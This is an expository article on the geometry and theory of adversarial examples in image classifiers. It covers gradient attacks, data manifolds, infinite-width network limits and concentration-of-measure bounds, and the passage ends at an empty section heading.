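# The geometry of adversarial vulnerability as data and network size grow

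## What does it mean to study adversarial examples in a limit?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though it is very close to one the model gets right. In the familiar cases, someone alters a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to see, and a classifier that had recognised the picture now labels it an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random changes do far less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, half of the digits were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth of that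 size reduced accuracy to zero.

Networks and training sets have grown enormously since then, but the weakness remains. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks still fall far short of human vision in this respect. One way to find out whether further growth could help is to calculate what happens as networks and training sets become infinitely large. The ideal gas law comes from a similar calculation with infinitely many particles, yet it describes a real volume of gas well, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters is large enough to make this approach worth trying. But a network and its data have several sizes, and the answer can depend on which of them becomes infinite, and when.

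### Perturbations and the attacks that find them

An attacker adds a change δ to an input x made up of d numbers (for a colour image, three per pixel). The perturbation radius ε is the largest size δ may have, as measured by a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single length. Two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign, so an ℓ∞ radius of ε lets the attacker shift every number in the input by up to ε at once. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line length, so an ℓ₂ radius limits the combined size of the changes to all d numbers. The choice matters because the same change can have very different lengths under the two norms. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs with d = 3,072, the most common setting is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Changing every number by that amount gives an ℓ₂ length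 of about 1.74, more than fifty times as much.

Attackers measure their success by the loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's output for x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the usual definition of expected error:

$$\text{adversarial risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

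The expectation is over the data distribution, and the maximum replaces each test input with the worst input within the allowed radius. For classifiers, people usually report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius.

Nobody can search the whole neighbourhood of a 3,072-dimensional input, so attacks approximate the maximum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did it by treating the loss as a straight-line function near x. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the list of d slopes that tell how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. Adding δ then changes the loss by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. Under an ℓ∞ radius the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, and each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the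 same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Many tiny contributions add up, so an invisible change can have a large effect. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no other allowed step raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and the step with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

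Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a single long step can overshoot. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes the obvious repair, which is to take many short steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and clip the result so that no pixel strays more than ε from its original value. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues this is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

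Here α is the step length and Π_ε is the clipping (for other norms, a projection back onto the allowed ball). They also started the procedure from many random points around the same image. The runs ended in different places with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

Both methods use the gradient to choose their steps. If the gradient at x is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and FGSM returns the original input. An adversarial example may still exist within ε, but this attack cannot find it. Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because the gradients are uninformative, not because the model is robust. For the same reason, robust accuracy measured with particular attacks is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that those attacks missed.

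### The data manifold

Photographs take up very little of the space of possible images. A 32-by-32 grid filled with random colours looks like static, and practically never like a cat. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines the data manifold as the support of the data distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs the distribution can produce. The manifold's dimension k is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a data point and stay on the manifold. If the input space has dimension d, the codimension d − k is the number of independent directions that leave the manifold.

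For natural images, far more directions lead off the manifold than along it. Salvatore and colleagues applied two estimators of dimension to the images of a single CIFAR-10 class and got about 10 from one and about 20 from the other. With k = 20 and d = 3,072, 3,052 directions lead off the manifold. The estimator that gave 20 tends to underestimate when samples are few, so the true k could be higher, but it would have to be more than 75 times as large for the two kinds of direction to be equally numerous. A smooth manifold is also an idealisation, because a little independent sensor noise in every pixel spreads the distribution over all d dimensions, but the data still stay close to a low-dimensional surface.

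At any point on a smooth manifold, we can split a gradient into a tangential gradient, which runs along the manifold, and a normal gradient, which is perpendicular to it. The tangential gradient measures how the model responds when one plausible input turns into another, and the normal gradient measures how it responds to changes that never occur in the data.

The smallest example that has both parts fits in a plane. Suppose every input has the form (t, t), so the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, with d = 2, k = 1 and codimension 1. The correct output at (t, t) is t, and the class is positive or negative according to the sign of t. Here are two functions that give the correct output everywhere on the line:

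$$F_+(x)=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+5\,(x_1-x_2),\qquad F_-(x)=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}-5\,(x_1-x_2)$$

On the line the last term vanishes and the two agree. Off the line they tilt in opposite directions.

| Input | F₊ | F₋ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), on the line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4), on the line | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.6), off the line | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.6, 0.4), off the line | 1.5 | −0.5 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 who starts at (0.5, 0.5) and stays on the line can only lower the output to 0.4, which doesn't change the class. Stepping off the line to (0.4, 0.6) flips the class under F₊, and FGSM finds that step at once because F₊ has slopes of 5.5 in x₁ and −4.5 in x₂. Both functions have a slope of about 0.71 along the line, but their slopes at right angles to it are about +7.07 and −7.07. These normal slopes cancel when the two functions are averaged, and the claim that Bayesian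 averaging protects a network builds on this cancellation.

Calling (0.4, 0.6) an adversarial example requires an assumption, because the data on the line don't determine the correct class at that point. The field's convention is to assume that a small enough change doesn't change the true class. This is reasonable for a photograph when the changes are invisible, but for a point in the plane it has to be stipulated.

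### Three descriptions of a very wide network

A model is overparametrised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly, wrong labels included. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes how the set of perfect fits changes with the number of parameters. Below a threshold, no setting of the weights fits the training data perfectly. At the threshold, perfect fits first appear, as a thin set. Above it, they typically form a large connected region, and training has to end somewhere in it. Theorists usually add parameters by widening the network, which means raising the number m of neurons in each layer. With one hidden layer, the number of parameters p grows in proportion to m; between two hidden layers of width m there are m² weights. The limit of a network as m goes to infinity depends on how its weights are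 scaled and whether it is trained.

Start with a network that nobody has trained. Its output is a sum of m contributions, one from each hidden neuron, and each contribution has a random weight whose variance is proportional to 1/m, so that the sum neither vanishes nor explodes. By the central limit theorem such a sum becomes Gaussian as m grows, and the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process. A single function of two inputs, its kernel, then settles everything. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, write it for one hidden layer as

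$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,C(x,x')$$

where σ_b² and σ_w² set the variances of the biases and weights, and C is the average product of a hidden neuron's activity at x and its activity at x′. Two inputs that excite the same neurons get similar outputs. Bayesian neural networks, which predict by averaging over weights in proportion to how well they agree with the data, take this distribution as their starting point.

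Now train the network by gradient descent, keeping the same scaling. Each weight hardly moves, but there are so many of them that their small movements add up to a substantial change in the output. One may therefore replace the network by its first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀:

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\sum_{j=1}^{p}(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}(x,\theta_0)$$

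This is linear in the weights, though still a complicated function of x. Write ∇_θ f(x) for the list of the p derivatives in the sum. Training depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x)·∇_θ f(x′), which measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output at x. In the infinite-width limit, the NTK stays fixed throughout training. With squared loss and small steps, training then amounts to kernel regression, a classical method that builds its prediction at x from the kernel's values between x and each training input. This is the kernel regime, or "lazy" training. It is convenient because one can write down the trained network without training anything. But the hidden neurons respond to an image after training just as they did before, which Simon and colleagues take as a sign that this is the wrong infinite-width limit to study.

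The third description comes from dividing the output by m where the kernel regime divides by √m. The untrained network then outputs zero in the limit, and the weights have to travel a real distance before the output can match the data. Individual neurons no longer matter, only how the population of neurons spreads over possible weights. For one hidden layer Huang and Deng write the network as an average over that population:

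$$f_\rho(x)=\int a\,\sigma(w^{\top}x)\,\rho(a,w)\,da\,dw$$

Here σ is the neuron's response function, w holds its input weights, a is its output weight, and ρ is the distribution that training reshapes. This is the mean-field or feature-learning regime. The contrast with lazy training is visible even in fairly small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss fell while the weights barely moved.

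State-of-the-art networks work in the feature-learning regime, according to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025), so a theorem about the other two regimes may not apply to them. However, the regimes are a little less distinct than their labels suggest. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) narrows the common claim that the kernel regime learns no features, noting that one much-cited comparison concerns a network with a single hidden layer and an identity activation.

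### Which quantity grows first

The width m can grow, and the parameter count p grows with it. The number n of training samples and the input dimension d can also grow. Counting equations is enough to show that "infinite data and an infinite network" covers several different situations.

In a model that is linear in its p weights, such as a network in the kernel regime, fitting each of n training samples exactly imposes one linear equation on the weights. If the equations are independent and n is at most p, the weights that fit all the samples form a set of dimension p − n, so the data leave a share 1 − n/p of the weight directions free. If n is fixed and p goes to infinity, this share tends to 1. If p is fixed and n grows, the share reaches 0 when n equals p and stays there. If both grow with p = 2n, the share is always one half. The limiting share therefore depends on how n and p grow,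 even though both become infinite in all three cases once the remaining limit is taken in the first two.

A real training run has a fixed n and p, so in practice we use the limit closest to those values. With a hundred parameters per sample, the share is 0.99, and the first limit is a good approximation.

The geometry of the data can make this count misleading, because it can make some equations redundant. In the plane example, let the model be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A sample (t, t) with correct output t requires t(w₁ + w₂) = t, so w₁ + w₂ = 1 for any nonzero t. A million samples from the line therefore constrain the weights no more than one nonzero sample does. One of the two weight directions stays free however many samples are added. F₊ and F₋, with weights (5.5, −4.5) and (−4.5, 5.5), both fit the data and differ only along that direction.

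Mathematicians say that two limits commute when the order in which they are taken doesn't affect the result. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) uses a strict definition for width and depth, which requires the network's output to approach the same function whenever both go to infinity, no matter how much faster one grows than the other. Hayou (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, proved that the two limits commute in untrained residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input, if the corrections are scaled to keep the output from growing without bound. Earlier work had suggested that the limits do not commute in some other networks.

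People also take training time to infinity, often without saying so. Lauditi and colleagues compared two procedures in the feature-learning regime. In the first, a finite-width network trains with added noise until it settles, and then the width is taken to infinity. In the second, the width is taken to infinity first, and then noise-free training with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) runs forever. Both procedures produce a kernel predictor whose kernel has adapted to the data, but the two kernels differ. Noise accounts for part of the difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of limits. It does show that "a fully trained, infinitely wide network" is an incomplete description.

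For adversarial examples, the relevant quantities are n and m. Carbone and colleagues work in what they call the large-data, overparametrised limit, where all trained networks agree on the data manifold but may disagree off it. Bortolussi and colleagues specify the order of the limits, first letting the last hidden layer become infinitely wide and then letting the number of samples grow. In the linear count with independent equations, this is the order that leaves the share of free directions at 1. Other theories keep the ratio of samples to width fixed as both increase.

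When d grows, we also have to decide how ε changes with it. An ℓ∞ radius of ε permits changes of ℓ₂ length up to ε√d, so if the ℓ∞ radius stays constant, the attacker can make changes of ever larger ℓ₂ length. If the ℓ₂ radius is instead held constant at ε, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all d coordinates can move each one by only ε/√d, which shrinks as d grows.

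## Does high-dimensional input space make adversarial examples unavoidable?

If adversarial examples followed from the high dimension of input space alone, no amount of data or width would remove them. Several researchers have argued something close to this from geometry, without a theory of how networks train, but they disagree about which dimension is responsible. Some attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of the space that the data fill, some to the codimension of the data manifold, and one recent paper to the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class.

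### Why a small set of errors is close to everything

If points are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the squares of each point's coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, each square averages 1/d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d, or about 0.045 when d = 500. When d is large, nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever axis runs through the poles. This is an example of concentration of measure.

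Now suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors farthest from everything else is a cap around one pole. This is an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a ball has the smallest surface for its volume. The cap consists of the points whose first coordinate exceeds α/√d for some α. When d is large, that coordinate is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d, so α is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, and it reaches the cap by moving about α/√d. Any other arrangement puts the errors closer on average, so

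$$\text{average distance to the nearest error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha=\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, α is 2.33 and the distance is 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, where d = 3, the distance from the equator to a polar cap with 1% of the surface is 1.37. In high dimensions, greater accuracy adds little distance. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises α only to 4.75 and the distance to 0.21.

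### Two spheres and fifty million samples

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this reasoning in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They drew inputs from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other, and could generate as many new points as they needed. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 10 million test points from each sphere.

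Projected gradient descent still found mistakes when it was modified to rescale the input to its original length after each step, which kept the search on the sphere. The nearest errors it found on the inner sphere were 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. These errors lie on the data manifold, which has dimension 499 and codimension 1. The same attack found no errors when d was below 100.

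At an error rate of one in ten million, the formula above would allow an average distance of up to 0.23. Sampling found no errors, so the network's true error rate is unknown. Gilmer and colleagues therefore tested the formula on networks whose errors they could count. They trained 60, using three architectures and training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and took measurements at several stages of training. Whenever the error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance was close to the maximum the formula allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed the same curve as a far simpler one. Rearranging these networks' errors could therefore have increased the distance only slightly, and a larger increase would have required a lower error rate.

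A network can have no adversarial examples on either sphere, even in 500 dimensions. One of the three architectures squares the output of its hidden neurons, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates zᵢ, it assigns an input to the inner sphere when Σαᵢzᵢ² is less than 1. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did. After training on one million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were out of range. A typical point's length is spread evenly over the coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and errors in individual coefficients average out. An attacker can cause a mistake by moving the point along the sphere to concentrate its length in the coordinates with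 the worst coefficients. Another architecture, also trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, still had adversarial examples on the spheres.

### What "unavoidable" requires of the data

The sphere argument depends on a nonzero error rate and on data that spread evenly in many directions, but handwritten digits don't spread evenly. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set for MNIST by cutting off 1% of the digits along a direction in which digits vary most. The average ℓ₂ distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, and the geometry of the digits doesn't force errors to be that close.

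Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. For any data distribution, among all possible error sets of a given size, the one with the least data within ε of it gives the lowest adversarial risk that a classifier with that error rate can have. They estimated this minimum for image benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10 by searching over simple shapes. In most settings, the best robustly trained networks had much higher adversarial risk than this minimum. A wider search could only lower the estimate, so apart from sampling error the true gap is at least as large as the one they found.

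A classifier without any errors escapes this bound. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved one that it doesn't escape. Draw a point from a class on the unit sphere, and let the classifier assign at most half of the sphere to that class. Then the classifier either gets the point wrong or changes its answer within a distance ε, with probability at least

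$$1-V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

where V is the highest density the class reaches, relative to an even spread over the sphere. If the two classes are the northern and southern hemispheres, V is 2, and with d = 500 and ε = 0.1 the probability is 90%. That holds for the perfect classifier too. But in this example a step across the equator also changes the true class, so what the bound detects is that the classes touch. It also depends heavily on V. If a class packs its probability into a tiny part of the sphere, V can grow exponentially with d, and then the bound drops below zero and tells us nothing.

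In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked when a robust classifier exists. An input is safe only if everything within ε of it gets the right label, so the safe inputs of a class lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to it. In high dimensions, this leaves very little volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves about 4 parts in a hundred trillion of its volume. A robust classifier can therefore exist only if at least one class puts nearly all of its probability into an exponentially small volume. Pal and colleagues call such a class concentrated, but "localised" is less likely to be confused with concentration of measure, which is nearly the opposite property.

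Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small volume. If the classes are also more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be robust by giving every input within ε of a class that class's label. So adversarial examples of size ε are unavoidable only if different classes come within 2ε of each other. Human vision is good evidence that classes of everyday photographs mostly don't come this close when ε is too small a change to see.

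Pal and colleagues also built an example on the sphere where a robust classifier exists despite the high dimension. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with all distances from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, practically all of the second class is near the equator, about 1.57 from P. A boundary at distance 0.5 from P is at least 0.4 from the entire first class and from all but a negligible share of the second. Their theorems prove that such boundaries exist but don't provide a method for training a network to find one.

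### Right on the manifold, wrong beside it

The errors in *Adversarial Spheres* lie on the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider errors that lie just off it. The points within ε of the manifold form a tube around it, and a robust classifier has to be right throughout this tube. The manifold has only k dimensions while the tube has d, and a classifier can be perfect on the manifold but wrong in much of the tube. The function F₊ from the plane example is a simple example of this.

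High codimension makes the tube hard to cover with samples. Suppose that training guarantees the right label within ε of each of n training points. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked versions of its inputs, aims at a guarantee of this kind. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the balls around the training points fill at most a share of roughly

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{n\,\varepsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)}$$

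of the tube, where vol_k(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. For fixed k and n, this goes to zero as d grows. One of their test cases consists of two parallel squares, 20 by 20 and a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both squares completely. At codimension 500, the same balls fill less than 1% of the tube. The number of samples it takes to cover the manifold depends on k alone, but the number it takes to cover the tube also rises with the codimension.

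This argument differs from the one about spheres, where d and k grew together while the codimension stayed at 1, and the bound applied only if there was some test error. Here k stays fixed, and the test error can be exactly zero because every test point lies on the manifold.

To check the prediction, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. On average, the networks became steadily easier to attack as the dimension rose. In the plane (codimension 1), 88% of FGSM perturbations came within 10° of the normal directions, which are perpendicular to the circles. In 501 dimensions (codimension 500), 93% did. These angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because in 501 dimensions almost any random direction would fall within 10° of the normal directions, and in the plane the normal is the shortest way to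 the other circle. The fall in robustness is better evidence, since only the codimension changed.

High codimension alone still doesn't make a classifier fail, because the extra directions are harmful only if the classifier responds to them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell gave the same attacked inputs to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, and it classified essentially all of them correctly at every codimension. This is because a step of length t at right angles to the plane of the circles adds t² to the squared distance from every training point, so the closest training point doesn't change.

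*Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2018), a forerunner of the later Bayesian work, suggested why a classifier's decision boundary might lie very close to the data. It considered logistic regression on data that occupy only a few of many dimensions. As in the plane example, the data don't determine the boundary's tilt in the other dimensions. If these tilts are essentially random and there are enough of them, at least one will almost certainly bring the boundary very close to the data. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti offered this as intuition, not a proof, and it depends on the tilts being random. They also proposed a Bayesian treatment as one way to handle the unconstrained directions.

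### The region a network assigns to a class

The input dimension d and the data manifold are the same for every network trained on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy ranges from 0% to above 70%. Neither input dimension nor codimension can explain this spread. Salvatore and colleagues propose using the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold, which varies from network to network. The perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all possible inputs, including static, that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

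To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network is confident enough. They then measure how widely the samples spread. One measure is the participation ratio, computed from the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal axes:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in r directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is r. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy and no robustness, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A second estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500. The same two estimators give only about 10 and 20 for real photographs of a class. Salvatore and colleagues also found high ratios on larger images with 150,528 input numbers. The ratio exceeded 130,000 for a standard ImageNet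 classifier and 135,000 for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, even when the caption was gibberish.

They call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than a person would. The gap would also explain why attacks succeed, since a region that extends in almost every direction is close to almost every point. In a toy model where the region is an ellipsoid at a random place in the unit cube, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072.

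Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random images. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, some 25 times that of the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't become robust unless this dimension falls. The correlation is clear, but the sampling method makes it harder to interpret. If a network's region lies a short step from every noise image, then samples that start as noise will end up nearly as spread out as the noise itself, and the ratio will be close to d. The high dimension and the short distance may therefore reflect the same property. Adversarial training may also shrink the regions and improve robustness by separate routes. Training a network directly for low-dimensional regions would be a stronger test of the claim.

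### More pixels, easier attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of input dimension most directly, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, so that the input dimension d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. The three tasks were to recognise vegetable seeds, to recognise dishes of food, and to tell which of ten image generators had made a picture. They trained 192 networks, some adversarially and some with filters meant to remove perturbations. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

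For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 for the dishes, 15 for the seeds and more than 20 for the generators as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels on a side. Whether this means the attacks became easier depends on how the change is measured. Its total ℓ₂ length increased in all three tasks, for example from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the dishes, because there were 39 times as many numbers to alter. But enlarging an image together with its perturbation would increase the ℓ₂ length 6.25-fold, the same factor as the side of the image. The actual increase was much smaller, so the attacks did become easier relative to the size of the picture.

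Concentration of measure seems to predict exactly this. Shafahi and colleagues have a version of their theorem for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and with a typo corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues it puts the probability of an error or an adversarial example within an ℓ₂ distance ε at no less than

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where uniform noise has density 1. Take CIFAR-10's usual radius, which corresponds to an ℓ₂ length of 1.74. If a class were nowhere more than 1,000 times as dense as noise, over 99% of its images would be vulnerable.

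Real classes are far denser. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and computed its volume. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class fitted into a volume of about e^(−0.80d), so U is at least about 10^1,067. The volume shrank as resolution increased, to about e^(−2.91d) at 96 by 96 pixels. With such values the bound is far below zero. The estimate has a weakness, because most of the images were flipped, cropped or filtered copies of a few hundred originals per class, and a true class is surely more varied. But it would have to be wrong by more than a thousand orders of magnitude for the bound to be informative. The classes are thus localised, as Pal and colleagues require, but nobody knows how to measure whether real image classes are also far enough apart.

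So attacks became easier as dimension grew, even though the theorem makes no prediction for this data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open, but an older experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests one. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, which raises d and the codimension but adds no information. They proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the image, is the same at every resolution, because a classifier could average each block back into one pixel. Yet networks with standard training became far more vulnerable as the digits grew. Adversarially trained networks didn't, and the ℓ₂ changes they withstood doubled whenever the side of the image doubled. In this experiment, the added vulnerability came from how the networks used the extra directions, not from the data. Photographs are a less clean test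 because higher resolution also adds detail, and on them even adversarially trained networks became less robust.

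## If a network fits the whole data distribution, where can an attack still point?

Suppose a network trains on unlimited data and fits it perfectly, so that its loss is zero at every point of the data manifold. An attacker who stays on the manifold then finds no mistakes. Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. built their theory on this case. They concluded that a successful attack must point off the manifold, and therefore that the data near a vulnerable point must have a lower dimension than the input space. This is nearly right, but they state it in terms of the gradient of the loss, and that version fails when the loss is exactly zero.

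### The zero-loss lemma

If the data manifold has full dimension around a point x, so that it contains a d-dimensional ball of radius ε centered at x, then a perfect network has zero loss throughout the ball. The loss gradient is therefore zero inside the ball, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. No other attack within the ball can succeed either, since the network gives the correct output for every input in it.

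Carbone and colleagues then use the contrapositive of this lemma. If the gradient at x gives an attacker a useful direction, no such ball can exist, so k must be smaller than d near x. The loss is still constant along the manifold, so its tangential gradient is zero and any remaining gradient must be normal to it.

Whether an attack can leave the data also depends on its radius. If the data fill a solid disc in the plane, then k = d = 2, but an attack of radius 0.1 that starts 0.05 from the rim can still step outside the disc, where the data don't constrain the network. The lemma's guarantee covers this point only up to a radius of 0.05. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states more generally that a classifier that is optimal on the data can have adversarial examples only if the data don't fill the whole domain. A low-dimensional manifold is the extreme case, because an arbitrarily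 small step from any point can leave it.

Bortolussi and colleagues state the lemma for smooth closed manifolds, which usually means manifolds with finite extent and no edge. Any such manifold in a d-dimensional space has k < d. For example, a shape that fills part of the plane must have an edge, so it isn't closed in this sense. Their conclusion therefore holds whatever the network does, which makes the version with the ball more informative.

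Low dimension is necessary for this kind of vulnerability but not sufficient. If we replace the 5 in the plane example's F₊ with a coefficient c, the function still fits the line perfectly for every c. When c is at least 0.5, an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 who starts at (0.5, 0.5) can lower the output to 0.5 − 0.2c, so the class flips only if c exceeds 2.5.

### Do wide networks reach zero loss?

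The assumption of zero loss on the whole manifold comes from theorems about very wide networks. *Additional theory background and proofs*, the supplement to the paper by Carbone and colleagues, cites three and mainly follows Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*. Their setting is the mean-field regime, where a network with m neurons has the output

$$f_m(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,\varphi(x,z_i)$$

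Here zᵢ holds a neuron's input weights, φ is its response and cᵢ is its output weight. Gradient descent minimises the squared error averaged over the entire data distribution, not over a finite sample. For each possible neuron z, define

$$V(z)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_m(x)-f^*(x))\,\varphi(x,z)\big]$$

where f* is the correct function. V(z) measures how strongly the remaining error correlates with the response of neuron z. A neuron with nonzero V can reduce the error by changing its output weight, so training comes to rest only when V is zero for every neuron in the network. A small network can get stuck this way with a large error, because it may lack the kind of neuron it needs.

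An infinitely wide network can start with neurons of every kind, and no kind disappears in any finite training time. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden argue that such a network can't settle while V is nonzero anywhere, even for kinds of neuron that are dying out. Its final error is therefore uncorrelated with every possible neuron. If the neurons are varied enough that only the zero function is uncorrelated with all of them, the error is zero almost everywhere on the data manifold. In experiments with a function from statistical physics, on spheres in up to 25 dimensions, the error of finite networks fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted.

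The theorem requires noise-free labels, a correct function that such a network can represent, and a population of neurons that converges instead of drifting off to infinity. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden acknowledge that the proof is formal rather than rigorous in places. The theorem applies to the case of interest, data on a thin manifold, because they explicitly allow such inputs. The supplement lists a further condition, that the input distribution is not degenerate, which would seem to exclude such data, but the assumption it cites is about the initial weights.

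The order of limits is a more serious difficulty. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden start with unlimited data, using either the exact average over the data distribution or fresh samples at every step, and then let width and training time grow. Bortolussi and colleagues take the width to infinity before the number of samples, n. An infinitely wide network trained on n fixed samples can have zero loss at those samples and still be wrong between them, so this order requires a separate argument about generalisation. The result is plausible for a smooth function with noise-free labels, but the theorem they cite doesn't prove it.

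The fit also concerns the network's values, not its slopes. Suppose the output along the manifold is off by 0.001 sin(1000t), where t is the distance travelled. The error never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. A gradient attack may follow this slope, but it gains almost nothing while it stays on the manifold.

### A perfect fit leaves the normal gradient free

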